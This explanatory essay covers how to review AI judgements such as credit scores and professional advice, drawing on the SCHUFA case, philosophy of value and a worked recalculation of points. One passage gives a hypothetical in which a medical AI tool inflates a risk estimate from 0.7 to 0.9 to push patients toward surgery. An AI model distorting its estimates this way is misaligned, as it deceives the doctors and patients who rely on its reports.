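# Reviewing AI judgements that cannot be verified: risk ratings, credit scores, professional advice and forecasts

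## The parts of a risk rating and which of them are facts

Banks, doctors, lawyers and private individuals now use automated systems whose answers are judgements, such as a borrower's risk grade, a recommendation for an operation, an opinion on a lawsuit or a forecast that a firm will go bankrupt. These answers are harder to check than a date or a sum. For example, no register lists the people who are truly "high risk". But most of these judgements contain much that a reviewer could look up or recompute, mixed with choices that can't be checked that way, and a review begins by separating the two.

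In July 2018, for example, a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for an "EasyCredit" loan of 5,000 euros. The bank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, about her and received a score of 85.96%, described as "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan. Yet SCHUFA's database held no negative entries about her payments, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which gives the fullest account of the case.

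A *factual claim* is a statement that one can compare with a record, a measurement or an event. An *evaluative claim* ranks, grades or recommends by applying a *standard* to facts. A standard consists of the criteria, weights and cut-offs that turn facts into a judgement, and a *cut-off* is the score at which the label or the decision changes. An *evaluative output* is an AI output whose main message is an evaluative claim. To *verify* a claim is to establish whether it is true by comparing it with a fact available to the checker. To *review* a judgement is to assess whether it was reached and expressed as a stated standard requires. The *outcome* is the later event that a prediction is about, here repayment or default.

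| Part | In the 2018 case | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Her accounts and contracts; no negative entries | Factual | The books of the banks and the public registers behind the entries |
| Calculation | The scorecard, applied to her data, gives 85.96% | Factual | Running the same scorecard on the same data |
| Probability | Of people with data like hers, about 86 in 100 pay | Factual, but about a group | Outcomes across many such borrowers |
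| Label | "Significantly increased to high risk" | Evaluative | A written scale settles whether the score belongs in this band; the scale itself is a matter for review |
| Refusal | TeamBank does not lend | Evaluative, though the refusal itself is an event on record | Review against the bank's lending policy |
| Reasons | EasyCredit borrowers default more often than others | Factual, as an account of what moved the score | The scorecard's weights; whether the reasons suffice is a matter for review |

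### Data and calculation

SCHUFA stores names, dates of birth and addresses, contracts such as current accounts, instalment loans and credit cards, and claims that people have left unpaid. It adds entries from public debtor directories and insolvency announcements. All of this is factual. For example, the issuing bank's records can establish whether someone held a given credit card. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on a question from a woman's lawsuit. The ruling records that she also wanted SCHUFA to erase some entries as incorrect.

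A file can also leave out something important even when every entry is true. SCHUFA, for example, has no information about income, as ZDFheute's *Schufa-Score* (2026) points out. A reviewer who only checks the entries will not consider whether a file without income is a good enough basis for judging a borrower, which is a question about the standard.

To calculate a score, SCHUFA sorts the stored data into types, such as previous payment defaults (their number, kind and duration) and the use of credit. It then assigns the person to a statistical group of people whose data looked similar in the past. TeamBank used its own scorecard, the "Individual SCHUFA Scorecard TeamBank III", instead of the bureau's ordinary score for banks. This scorecard drew on the bank's experience of defaults and, according to PPC Land, produced harsher predictions because EasyCredit attracts riskier applicants.

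The claim that this scorecard gives 85.96% for her data, and not 91%, is arithmetic, so anyone who has the scorecard can verify it. She could not, because SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and disclosed neither the elements of the calculation nor their weights. The definition of verifying includes the words "available to the checker" because of cases like this, where SCHUFA could verify a claim that the borrower could not. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that awards points for twelve criteria. Other consumers can add up the points themselves, so more people can now verify the same kind of claim. SCHUFA plans to retire the old system by the end of 2028.

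Checking the arithmetic does not show whether the scorecard was the right choice. If the general description holds for her, the same file would have made her look safer on the ordinary score for banks, and the two numbers could both be free of mistakes. Somebody decided that TeamBank's past borrowers were the right people to compare her with, and a reviewer can assess that decision but not verify it.

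### What 85.96% means

The 85.96% shown beside the words "high risk" is the probability that she will pay as agreed, not the chance of default. The Traunstein regional court, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), described a credit bureau's score as the probability that the person will fulfil credit-relevant contracts. The German consumer federation vzbv (2023) defines credit scores in the same way. The chance that she would not pay as agreed is therefore 100 − 85.96 = 14.04, or roughly 14%. The direction is worth confirming each time because SCHUFA also issues an "orientation value" that runs the opposite way, from 100 for the lowest risk to 600 for the highest.

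The method assumes, in the CJEU's description, that people with comparable characteristics will behave in similar ways. Read literally, the score means that of 100 people with data like hers, about 86 pay and 14 do not. A person with a clean file can therefore have a poor rating. SCHUFA tells consumers that a risk may exist even where it has no record of default, and that the size of that risk depends on how often payments in the peer group have failed.

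Such figures are easily read in other ways, though. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues list what a weather app's 20 percent chance of rain in Boston could mean: rain on 20 of 100 days with the same conditions, rain forecast by two meteorologists out of ten, certain rain over a fifth of the city, or even the severity of the rain. People would dress differently depending on which they believed. The paper adds that many neural networks' outputs are taken for probabilities only because they lie between 0 and 1. A credit score is easily misread as a description of one person. The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) explains it as expressing a person's creditworthiness, meaning their willingness and ability to pay. But "86 in 100" describes a group, and that figure can be right even if the person scored is among the group's most willing payers.

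Her own loan could not have shown whether the score was right either. She was refused, so the loan had no outcome. Had she received it, repayment would have been equally consistent with a score of 60% or 99%, and a default would not have refuted the score, which implies 14 defaults in every 100 such loans. The probability is still a factual claim, but testing it requires many outcomes. The test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

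### Label, refusal and reasons

Accounts differ on whether SCHUFA or TeamBank called the woman a "significantly increased to high" risk. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, attributes the label to SCHUFA. PPC Land attributes it to TeamBank, but also reports that the court required SCHUFA to explain why 85.96% counted as such a risk, which fits the first account better. Whoever applied the label also applied a cut-off, so the reviewer can ask that party for a justification.

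The label contains two claims. The first is that 85.96% falls into the band with this name, which anybody can check against a written scale. The second is that a 14% chance of default deserves to be called high, and there is nothing to check this against until somebody says what the rating is for. A lender that charges high interest may be able to absorb 14 defaults in 100 loans, while a lender with thin margins would soon be in trouble. Whether 14% is "high" therefore depends partly on how much a wrong decision costs.

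SCHUFA's new score runs from 100 to 999, and the top class, "excellent", begins at 779. It is a fact that a person with 790 points is in the top class under this scale, but where to draw the line is a choice. The complaints about the new score that vzbv (2026) collected are largely about such choices. One man wrote that he had more than 300,000 euros available at any time and no debts, and felt harmed by his score of 695. In the passage vzbv quotes, he doesn't dispute any entry or calculation. He could confirm that his points were correct and still object to the score. Other consumers reported that their grade dropped abruptly when the new system replaced the old one. Complaints can't establish how common this is, but they illustrate that a change in the standard can change a person's grade.

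One German court has treated the whole score as a value judgement. In LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), a claimant wanted a company to correct his score values after a deletion. The regional court refused, reasoning that a value judgement by its nature cannot be "incorrect". This seems about right for the label, but it is too sweeping when applied to everything that goes into a score. A percentage is wrong in the ordinary sense if it was computed from somebody else's unpaid bill or with an addition error. Even without such errors, the predicted rate of repayment may be far from the actual one. The court was deciding what a person can demand under data protection law, and its reasoning is a poor guide to what an auditor can check.

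The bank's refusal is a recorded fact, but whether it was justified depends on the bank's lending policy and on information beyond the score. SCHUFA calls its score "merely a decision-making aid" and stresses that lenders also use data on income and occupation, which it does not hold. TeamBank told the data protection authority that it requested the score for every application but treated it as one factor among many. SCHUFA therefore says it does not make the lending decision, and the bank that does make it cannot explain how the score was computed. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU saw a gap in legal protection, since the applicant might get an explanation from neither. An auditor who wants to trace how the data led to the refusal has to examine both organisations.

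The woman wanted to know what in her file had lowered her score. She received a general list of the types of data SCHUFA uses and an explanation that EasyCredit borrowers tend to default more often. All of that may be true, but it doesn't answer her question. A specific reason, such as the hypothetical "your newest credit card lowered your score by four points", would have been a factual claim that could be checked against the weights used in the calculation. Whether an explanation is detailed enough has to be judged against a legal standard, and in 2025 the Wiesbaden administrative court found that SCHUFA's explanation was not detailed enough.

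### One output and the system behind it

An auditor can check this one score or the system that produces all the scores, and the two checks find different faults. To check the one score, the auditor compares the borrower's entries with the banks' records, reruns the scorecard, and checks the label against the scale and the reasons against the weights. This could reveal that a loan she had repaid was still listed as open. But to find out whether people with a score of 86% repay 86% of the time, the auditor needs the outcomes for all borrowers with that score, and will also want to know who set the cut-offs and why. Even if the system performs well overall, an error in an individual's file can still make that person's score wrong.

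Cen and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case in which an auditor could not detect the problem from the single output alone. A patient can choose between surgery and a strict regimen of diet and exercise, and an AI tool estimates the probability that the condition will worsen without surgery. The doctor tends to advise against operating. Because most patients fail to keep to the regimen and many have recently declined surgery, the system infers that the doctor plays down the risk. Its designers built it to improve the final decision, so it raises the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 to push the doctor and patient towards surgery. The auditor would need a description of what the system optimises to see that the 0.9 is meant to persuade and is no longer an estimate of the risk.

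Their remedy is a product specification that would state what the inputs and outputs are and what they mean, where the training data came from, what the main modules do and how the system produces its output. Users would get a notice after every change. This would help a great deal with auditing the system, but a reviewer could not use it to check whether a nurse had typed a particular patient's history correctly.

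### The same parts in prose

A language model gives advice in sentences, with no scorecard behind them that can be rerun, but the advice still has the parts of a rating. Suppose a model answers a patient: "Your scan shows a torn meniscus. According to the guideline, a third of patients who start with physiotherapy need an operation later. Since you play football every week, surgery now is the better choice, though I cannot examine your knee." The tear is a factual claim that the radiologist's report can settle. The figure of a third is a probability about a group, and the weekly football is a reason. The answer also has two parts that the 2018 score lacked. One is cited evidence, which can be checked by looking for the figure in the guideline. The other is a stated limit, that the model cannot examine the knee. The answer leaves out the standard, which would set how many months of football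 are worth the risks of an operation. A patient with the same scan who cares less about football could accept every fact in the answer and sensibly choose physiotherapy.

Legal advice may also omit the probability. Suppose a tenant is told, "Your landlord gave you two months' notice and your lease requires three, so you have a strong case and should refuse to move out." A reader can check both periods in the documents and confirm that the notice was a month short. "Strong case" is a label like "high risk", but the advice includes no percentage and no scale to show whether a strong case starts at a 60% or a 90% chance of winning. The recommendation to stay also depends on an assumption about how much the tenant can afford to lose in court.

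A forecast is closer to fact than either. "The company will probably miss its bond payment next year, because its cash covers only five months of interest" contains a figure that can be checked against the balance sheet and an outcome that will be known on a set date. But unless someone translates "probably" into a number or a range, even a hundred such forecasts are hard to score once all the outcomes are known. If the model adds "so sell the bonds", it is making a recommendation, which depends on the price the investor can get today and how much risk they are willing to bear.

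## Why an overall judgement cannot be checked against a fact

The Landshut court's view that a value judgement cannot be "incorrect" is a claim about language. It implies that calling a borrower "high risk" is never true or false, whatever the borrower is like. But someone could agree that no record will settle whether a borrower is high risk and still believe there is a right answer.

The *semantic thesis* holds that evaluative claims are neither true nor false. The *epistemic thesis* holds that no fact available to a checker settles them, whether or not they can be true or false. The semantic thesis implies the epistemic one, because a checker cannot establish the truth or falsity of a claim that has neither. The epistemic thesis does not imply the semantic one, because a claim can be true or false even if nobody can check it. For example, the number of people who crossed London Bridge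 on 3 May 1850 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which.

An auditor needs only the epistemic thesis, not the semantic thesis, which is much harder to defend. If no available fact settles whether surgery is the better choice for a patient, the auditor has to review the advice against a standard, and does so in the same way whether the right answer is unknown or doesn't exist.

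### Can "high risk" be true or false?

The best-known defence of the semantic thesis is *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), by the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer was a logical positivist, part of a movement that began in Vienna and held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it. He asked whether statements of value pass that test.

Ayer first tried to translate them into statements of fact. "Right" might mean "generally approved of", "approved of by me", or "producing the greatest happiness". He rejected all of these because one can deny them without contradiction, for example by saying that some generally approved actions are wrong. He then turned to the "absolutists", who believe that statements of value are genuine propositions known by intuition. People's intuitions conflict, and Ayer saw no test that could decide between them, so on this theory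 statements of value would be unverifiable. His own principle ruled out unverifiable propositions, so he concluded that statements of value are not propositions at all. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and "wrongly" expresses a feeling about it, as a tone of horror would. On this view, when a bank writes "14% chance of default: high risk", it states only the percentage, and "high risk" expresses a feeling about it.

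The absolutists, as Ayer describes them, accept the epistemic thesis but reject the semantic one. Ayer needed the verification principle to get from the epistemic thesis to the semantic one, and few philosophers accept that principle today. His theory of value, emotivism, has also declined. *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* lists three deficiencies that led to this. The first is that emotivism denies there is any such thing as moral judgement, which conflicts with what people ordinarily mean.

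Peter Geach pressed a logical objection to Ayer's approach in the 1960s. Suppose a bank has the rule "If an applicant is high risk, ask for a guarantor". A clerk learns that an applicant is high risk and infers that she should ask for a guarantor. Her inference is clearly valid. But the rule expresses no alarm about anybody, so if "high risk" only expressed alarm, it would mean one thing in the rule and another in her premise that the applicant is high risk, and the inference would fail. The objection defeats the simple version of Ayer's approach, though later defenders have proposed elaborate repairs.

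A *moral realist* holds that there is a truth about what is right or better, which people can get wrong. Realists who rely on intuition, like Ayer's absolutists, give an auditor no observation to check a judgement against. Realists who define value by something observable pose a more serious problem for the epistemic thesis. If "the right lending decision" meant the one that leaves borrower and bank best off in total, an auditor with enough data could in principle verify it. But the auditor would first have to know that the definition is correct. Someone who thinks that applicants with equal records deserve equal terms, whatever the total, could accept all the data and still reject the definition, and no loan record could show who was right.

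Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defends a position between Ayer and the realist. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Suppose one doctor believes surgery is better for the football player with the torn meniscus and another believes it is not. One could argue that one of them must be mistaken, because surgery either is better or is not. Kölbel replies that truth is relative to a perspective, so a doctor is at fault only if she believes something that is untrue from her own. Many philosophers find relative truth hard to accept, and a reviewer need not take a side. But the idea is a reason not to treat every disagreement between competent reviewers as proof that one of them made a mistake. It doesn't excuse every disagreement, since a doctor who prefers surgery because she opened the wrong patient's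 scan is at fault on any theory.

Ayer, the realist and Kölbel disagree about what "surgery is better" means, but none of them can name a document that would settle it.

### Grades and their criteria

Many evaluative outputs are grades. J. O. Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) discusses the sorting of apples into classes such as "Extra Fancy". Once growers and buyers accept certain criteria of size and freedom from blemishes, the facts about an apple determine whether it is Extra Fancy, and a sorter who puts a bruised one in that box has made a mistake. But no fact about apples proves that size or blemishes ought to count.

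Ayer had come close to this view, though he started from radical scepticism about value. He thought that people can argue about a moral question only if they presuppose some system of values. Once they do, whether an action belongs to a type that they condemn is "a plain question of fact". So even if his scepticism is right, an auditor who is given a set of values can still check many judgements against it.

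A grade means more than its criteria, as R. M. Hare explained in *The Language of Morals* (1952). If "good strawberry" meant "sweet, juicy, firm, red and large strawberry", nobody could recommend a strawberry as good *because* it is sweet and juicy, since the sentence would only repeat itself. Hare therefore distinguished two kinds of meaning. The *descriptive meaning* of "good" is what a listener who knows the standard can infer about the strawberry, and its *evaluative meaning* is the recommendation. A new standard changes only the descriptive meaning.

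For example, a landlord who sees a worse grade after SCHUFA changed its scoring will probably take it as a warning about the tenant, though only the scale may have changed.

### Descriptions that contain a judgement

The words "good" and "right" describe little. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used the term *thick* for concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality, which describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova gives well-being as an example in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Well-being is good to have, and having it also involves a certain amount of health and not being lonely or depressed. "Risk" is slightly thick as well, since people speak of the risk of default but hardly ever of the risk of repayment.

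Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick word can be separated from the evaluation. Hare's followers think it can, at least in principle. Their opponents reply that someone who did not share the evaluation could not tell which new cases the word covers. Suppose two borrowers each missed three instalments, one because she was in hospital and the other because he had spent the money on a holiday. A checklist for "irresponsible borrower" that counts missed instalments would treat them alike. An exception for illness would distinguish them, but it would not cover a third borrower who missed his instalments because he was paying for his brother's funeral. Whoever adds each exception has to understand what people are criticising when they use the word. An extended checklist is good enough for many purposes, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it captures the word's meaning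 completely.

Some evaluative words also cause disputes that better definitions don't end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1955) imagined a championship that belongs to whichever team plays the game best, where every team has its own style. Unlike ordinary championships, which are decided at regular intervals by an agreed measure, this one has no final and no agreed way of weighing speed against strength, so each team's supporters keep claiming that theirs are the true champions. Gallie thought that "democracy", "art" and "social justice" work like this.

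*When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies the idea to "competence" and "professionalism" in medical education and restates Gallie's conditions. The concept must matter to people, be complex enough for reasonable people to weight its parts differently, and stay open to revision. The disputants must also know that they disagree, and they must share an original exemplar that each claims to represent truly. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) treats the shared exemplar as the key to the theory, although other interpreters play it down.

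By these conditions, "high risk" is not essentially contested. Two lenders who set the threshold at 5% and 20% don't each claim to be following an original example of a high-risk borrower. They have different margins, and they could easily agree on a number. "Fair" is a better candidate, because an official definition of fair lending would probably become one more position in the argument. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021) finds that attempts to firmly establish that such concepts exist have arguably failed. An auditor should therefore be slow to conclude that a dispute can't be settled just because it has lasted a long time.

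Thick words cause the most trouble in sentences that look purely factual. Alexandrova calls such a sentence a *mixed claim*, meaning an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. Her examples include "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists measure well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, and the choice can change the result. For instance, she cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

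Suppose a medical chatbot writes, "Patients who have the operation recover better." The sentence contains no "should", and it might come with a good citation. But "recover" could mean being free of pain after a year, returning to sport, or needing no further treatment, and surgery may do better on one of these and worse on another. Alexandrova warns that such claims risk *imposition*, which means building in values that the people concerned have good reason to reject, and *inattention*, which means not noticing that one has made a value judgement. As an example of inattention, she quotes a British Treasury economist: "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

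### How much evidence is enough

Value judgements can also enter a claim that contains no evaluative word. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner argued that researchers make the same decision when they choose a significance level in statistics. They commonly use 5% or 1%, and the data don't determine which.

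The argument applies to automated systems. "The scan shows no fracture" is a factual claim, and another scan or a surgeon could prove it wrong. But if a system prints that sentence whenever its confidence passes 95%, somebody chose that threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a fracture than to order an unnecessary second scan.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should supply probabilities and leave the decision to the people who know what is at stake. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a single decision by the scientist to accept or reject the hypothesis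 cannot suit both.

Jeffrey's method for decisions treats probability and stakes separately. For each action, the person deciding multiplies the value of each possible result by their degree of belief in it and adds up the products. They then choose the action with the highest total. In his example, someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the total for skating is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3. Staying on the shore scores zero, so the person should skate. If the soaking would be five times as bad, perhaps because the lake is far from any house, the total for skating becomes 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1. The person should then stay off the ice, even though their belief about whether it will hold has not changed.

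Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that his own account had great difficulties. For instance, physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a degree of confirmation. He wrote that these difficulties might defeat his account, but that they could not rescue Rudner's.

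For credit scoring, Jeffrey's advice seems right but incomplete. If a bureau reports 85.96%, lenders with wide margins and lenders with thin ones can both use the figure, whereas a bureau that reports only "high risk" has made part of their decision for them. Rudner's point about probabilities still partly applies, because somebody chose the scorecard that produced the 85.96%. That choice can rest on predictive accuracy alone, without an ethical judgement. But somebody also had to decide how accurate a scorecard must be before it is used on real applicants, and that decision depends on how much harm errors do.

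People who give advice have a further difficulty, since a patient who hears "30 percent" may well ask what the doctor would do. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She thinks these scientists must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

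### What a fixed standard settles

A strong objection to the epistemic thesis is that a judgement can be checked against a fact if it is defined by a measurable threshold. Suppose a bank defines "high risk" as a probability of default above 10%. The woman who applied for the EasyCredit loan had a score that implied 14.04%, so the label is true. Many everyday judgements work the same way. "Speeding" is a criticism, but a camera can establish that a driver doing 57 in a 50 zone is speeding.

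The objection refutes part of the thesis. "She is high risk under this scale" is a factual claim that anyone with the scale and the score can check, setting aside the question of what a probability means for a single person. This is a considerable gain, because two clerks with the same file must assign the same label, a borrower can prove that hers is wrong, and the bank cannot become stricter without changing a written rule.

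To get this far, the bank must also name the scorecard, decide whether a default means one late instalment or a debt it has given up on, and set the number of months over which it counts defaults. Each of these choices can change whether a borrower falls above or below the cutoff.

Ernest Nagel made a general version of the objection in *The Structure of Science* (1961), which Alexandrova discusses. He distinguished *appraising*, which endorses an ideal and judges things by it, from *estimating*, which only measures how far something has the features that define the ideal. Nagel thought scientists should confine themselves to estimating. A mixed claim then becomes a conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it", which a researcher can test without believing that well-being is life satisfaction.

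Alexandrova replies that choosing the "if" clause still requires a value judgement. Scientists could adopt the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree, and any way of resolving their disagreement is itself normative. Scientists could test every definition, but there are too many, and dropping some requires a judgement about which are plausible. They could leave the definition to philosophers or elected officials, but Alexandrova objects that evaluative choices come up throughout the research, and that researchers who know the facts are often well placed to make them. Developmental psychologists, for example, count attachment as part of a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans.

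Her last objection carries less weight in an audit than in a laboratory. A psychologist shouldn't have to consult a philosopher at every step, but an auditor has good reason to ask a bank to write down its definitions before applying them, even if the bank's own analysts are the best people to draft them. Her main point applies in both settings. After the bank has set the threshold at 10%, a rejected applicant can still argue that 10% is too low for a small loan. Rereading the scale won't settle that dispute, because being "high risk" under the scale is not the same as being too risky to lend to.

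Replacing "high risk" with "over 10%" throughout a document can reveal which of the two it is making. A statistical table will lose nothing, but the reader of a refusal letter will probably want to know why over 10% is too much. The original wording hid the fact that the letter doesn't explain this.

Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims, which also work well for reviewing the standard behind a rating. Researchers should state the value judgements in their measures, check whether the result holds under a different standard, and consult the people concerned if it doesn't. A borrower with a 60% chance of default is high risk on any scale that a lender would seriously propose, so reviewers needn't argue about the scale. But at 14% the label depends on the scale, so their time is better spent there. As an example of consultation, Alexandrova describes how the British statistics office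 asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed areas of national well-being were complete and well balanced. The office ended up including as many items as it practically could. A lender can't copy that solution, because adding criteria to a score doesn't settle where the cutoff for refusing a loan should be.

### "That's just your opinion"

In *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, John Corvino argues that the way schools often teach children to sort statements into facts and opinions is muddled. That scheme classes a risk label as an opinion and leaves little more to say about it. Most people class "Genocide is wrong", "God created the earth" and "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016" as opinions. Yet God either created the earth or did not, whatever anyone believes, and the 2016 election had a result.

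He thinks people mix up three other distinctions. The first separates beliefs from reality, but statements in both columns express beliefs, and either kind can be false. The second separates what depends on somebody's mind from what does not, which would move the creation of the earth into the fact column. The third separates describing from evaluating, but neither the election forecast nor the claim about God evaluates anything. An auditor who used the school scheme would misclassify many AI outputs. For example, the forecast that a company will probably miss its bond payment sounds like an opinion, but later events will provide evidence for or against it.

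Corvino suggests redefining a statement of fact as one with objective content and good evidence behind it, and an opinion as any other statement. This is tidier, but it would turn an entry in a credit file into an opinion whenever the supporting paperwork went missing. It is better for auditors to assess separately what kind of claim a statement makes and how well the evidence supports it. *Facts vs. Opinions* (2022), an article on teaching philosophy, recommends scrapping the distinction between fact and opinion, because students who regard moral claims as "just opinions" assume there is nothing to argue about.

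Corvino writes that "That's just your opinion" has no clear meaning, but people use it to stop the conversation. He suggests asking for reasons instead, and reasons can be factually wrong or inconsistent. A recommendation to operate may rest on a misread scan. A bank may label one applicant high risk at 12% and another medium risk at 13% on the same scorecard. Even Ayer, who denied that value judgements can be true, thought one could show people that they had the facts wrong or were being inconsistent.

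Reasons can also count against a standard. The complaint of the man with 300,000 euros and a score of 695 suggests a testable claim, although the school scheme would treat it as one opinion against another. The claim is that people with large savings and no debts leave fewer bills unpaid than their scores predict. If repayment records confirmed this, SCHUFA would have a reason to change the criteria, even though his score was correct under the old ones.

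## Checking the data and the calculation

It makes sense to check whether SCHUFA applied its criteria to the right facts before arguing about the criteria themselves. This part of a review can end in a yes or no. The reviewer obtains the file, checks that it describes the right person, traces the entries to their sources and asks for corrections. The reviewer then recomputes the score to see whether the label changes.

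### From the file back to its sources

In Germany, anyone can request a copy of the data behind their SCHUFA scores under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Since March 2026, SCHUFA has also offered a free online account that shows the data and the score. SCHUFA updates the account at the start of each calendar quarter, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Several criteria count months or years, so the reviewer should note the date of the data.

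The next step is to check that the entries in the file belong to the person. A true entry is still an error if it is in somebody else's file, and a shared name is weak evidence that two records belong together. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned a credit bureau that compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of the resulting alert. Dates of birth and earlier addresses help to distinguish people who share a name. SCHUFA awards 38 points if a company, usually a bank, has reported that it checked the person's identity. This only shows that somebody looked at an identity card, so a stranger's unpaid bill could still end up in the file.

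How to trace an entry depends on where it came from. Suppose a phone company reports an unpaid bill of 90 euros. SCHUFA accepts such a report if, among other things, the customer has not disputed the bill and has ignored at least two written reminders, the first of them at least four weeks old. The company must also have warned the customer about the report. A reviewer can ask for the letters and check the dates, because the company may have reported the bill too early even if the customer never paid it. SCHUFA copies other entries from public debtor registers, so a mistake in a register has to be corrected there first.

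Some consumers have had trouble getting their data or score checked. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) includes a consumer's report that SCHUFA would correct its record of how long he had lived at his address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. He also asked where the stored date had come from and got no answer. SCHUFA has good reason to ask for evidence, since otherwise people could overstate how long they had lived somewhere. But if he doesn't know who supplied the wrong date, he can't stop the same company from supplying it again. Another consumer asked SCHUFA to review his score and was told only that it was correct and could not be changed. Both cases reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, and vzbv chose them because they were especially striking.

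### Adding up the points

With the new score, SCHUFA shows consumers and companies the same total, out of 999 points. One of the twelve criteria is the age of the current address. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address and six points after that. The points then rise every year to 63 at ten years, and later reach 75 at fifteen years and 94 at twenty.

Suppose a woman has lived in the same flat for twelve years, but her file lists her as having moved in eight months ago. She has had her credit card and her current account, which has an overdraft, for ten years. The table shows her score before and after the correction.

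| Criterion | Her file | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | None | 264 | 264 |
| Age of current address | Eight months, corrected to twelve years | 6 | 63 |
| Inquiries and contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | One | 82 | 82 |
| Inquiries outside banking, past year | Two | 71 | 71 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Ten years | 74 | 74 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Ten years | 49 | 49 |
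| Identity check | Reported | 38 | 38 |
| Instalment loan status | No loan | 9 | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | None | 0 | 0 |
| Credit line, new instalment loans, longest remaining loan term | Full points assumed | 163 | 163 |
| **Total** | | **756** | **813** |

The 163 points in the last row are the most these three criteria can contribute, because the maximums for the other nine add up to 836, and 999 − 836 = 163. If she had fewer points there, both totals would drop by the same amount and the gap would still be 57.

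The correction raises her score enough to move her into the top class, "excellent". If the rest of her file had earned 100 points more, her total would have been 856 with the wrong date and 913 with the right one, and she would have been "excellent" either way. A reviewer who looked only at labels would then miss the error, which could still do harm later, for example if she applied for several credit cards and lost points.

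People who recalculate their own scores are more likely to make mistakes in counting than in adding. SCHUFA treats several inquiries about current accounts or credit cards within 28 days as one. If the woman asks three banks about credit cards in the same fortnight, she gets 82 points, whereas counting three separate inquiries would give her none. Debit cards don't count as credit cards. SCHUFA deducts nothing for the first inquiry in a year by an online shop, phone company or other firm outside banking, and 28 points for the second. An address doesn't move into the next age category until 31 days after the anniversary.

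The published points are also incomplete. SCHUFA says that an inquiry by a debt collection company can lower the score for twelve months, but its list of points for payment disruptions doesn't give a number for this. A person with such an inquiry can't work out from the list how many points they lost because of it.

Errors in the payment record do more damage than a wrong address. While a debt is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies only that there is an open payment problem. Suppose the woman's file lists the 90-euro phone bill as open, although she paid it six months ago. Once the phone company reports the payment, she has a score again, but with only 100 points for this criterion and a total of 649. If the bill was never hers, the entry should be deleted, and she should have the full 264 points and a total of 813. So the reviewer has to find out exactly what was wrong with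 the entry.

### What a correct total leaves open

If the file is accurate and the total of 813 is correct, SCHUFA followed its rule, but some details of the rule look odd. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no credit card, because they pose no credit risk of that kind. Someone who gets a first card has zero points for six months, then 14, and only 23 after a year. Under the heading of credit status, SCHUFA gives zero points for an instalment loan that is still running, even if the borrower has paid every instalment on time. A loan that ended in default also gets zero, though the default can reduce the score under other headings. A property loan gets 55 points. SCHUFA explains that people with such loans default less often, and that banks check them especially thoroughly before lending.

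A consumer in vzbv's report asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA says that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. This claim can be tested against repayment records, but SCHUFA doesn't include them with the published points. A borrower can therefore confirm that ten years at an address earn 63 points, but not that 63 reflects the risk more accurately than 30 would. SCHUFA calls the score the world's first completely transparent one, which is fair for how the points are added up but not for how SCHUFA set them.

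SCHUFA also changes its weights. It cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in its previous score for banks to around 20 percent, citing new shopping habits and new rules for counting inquiries. The published points fit the new figure, since inquiries can contribute at most 117 + 99 = 216 of the 999 points, or about 22 percent.

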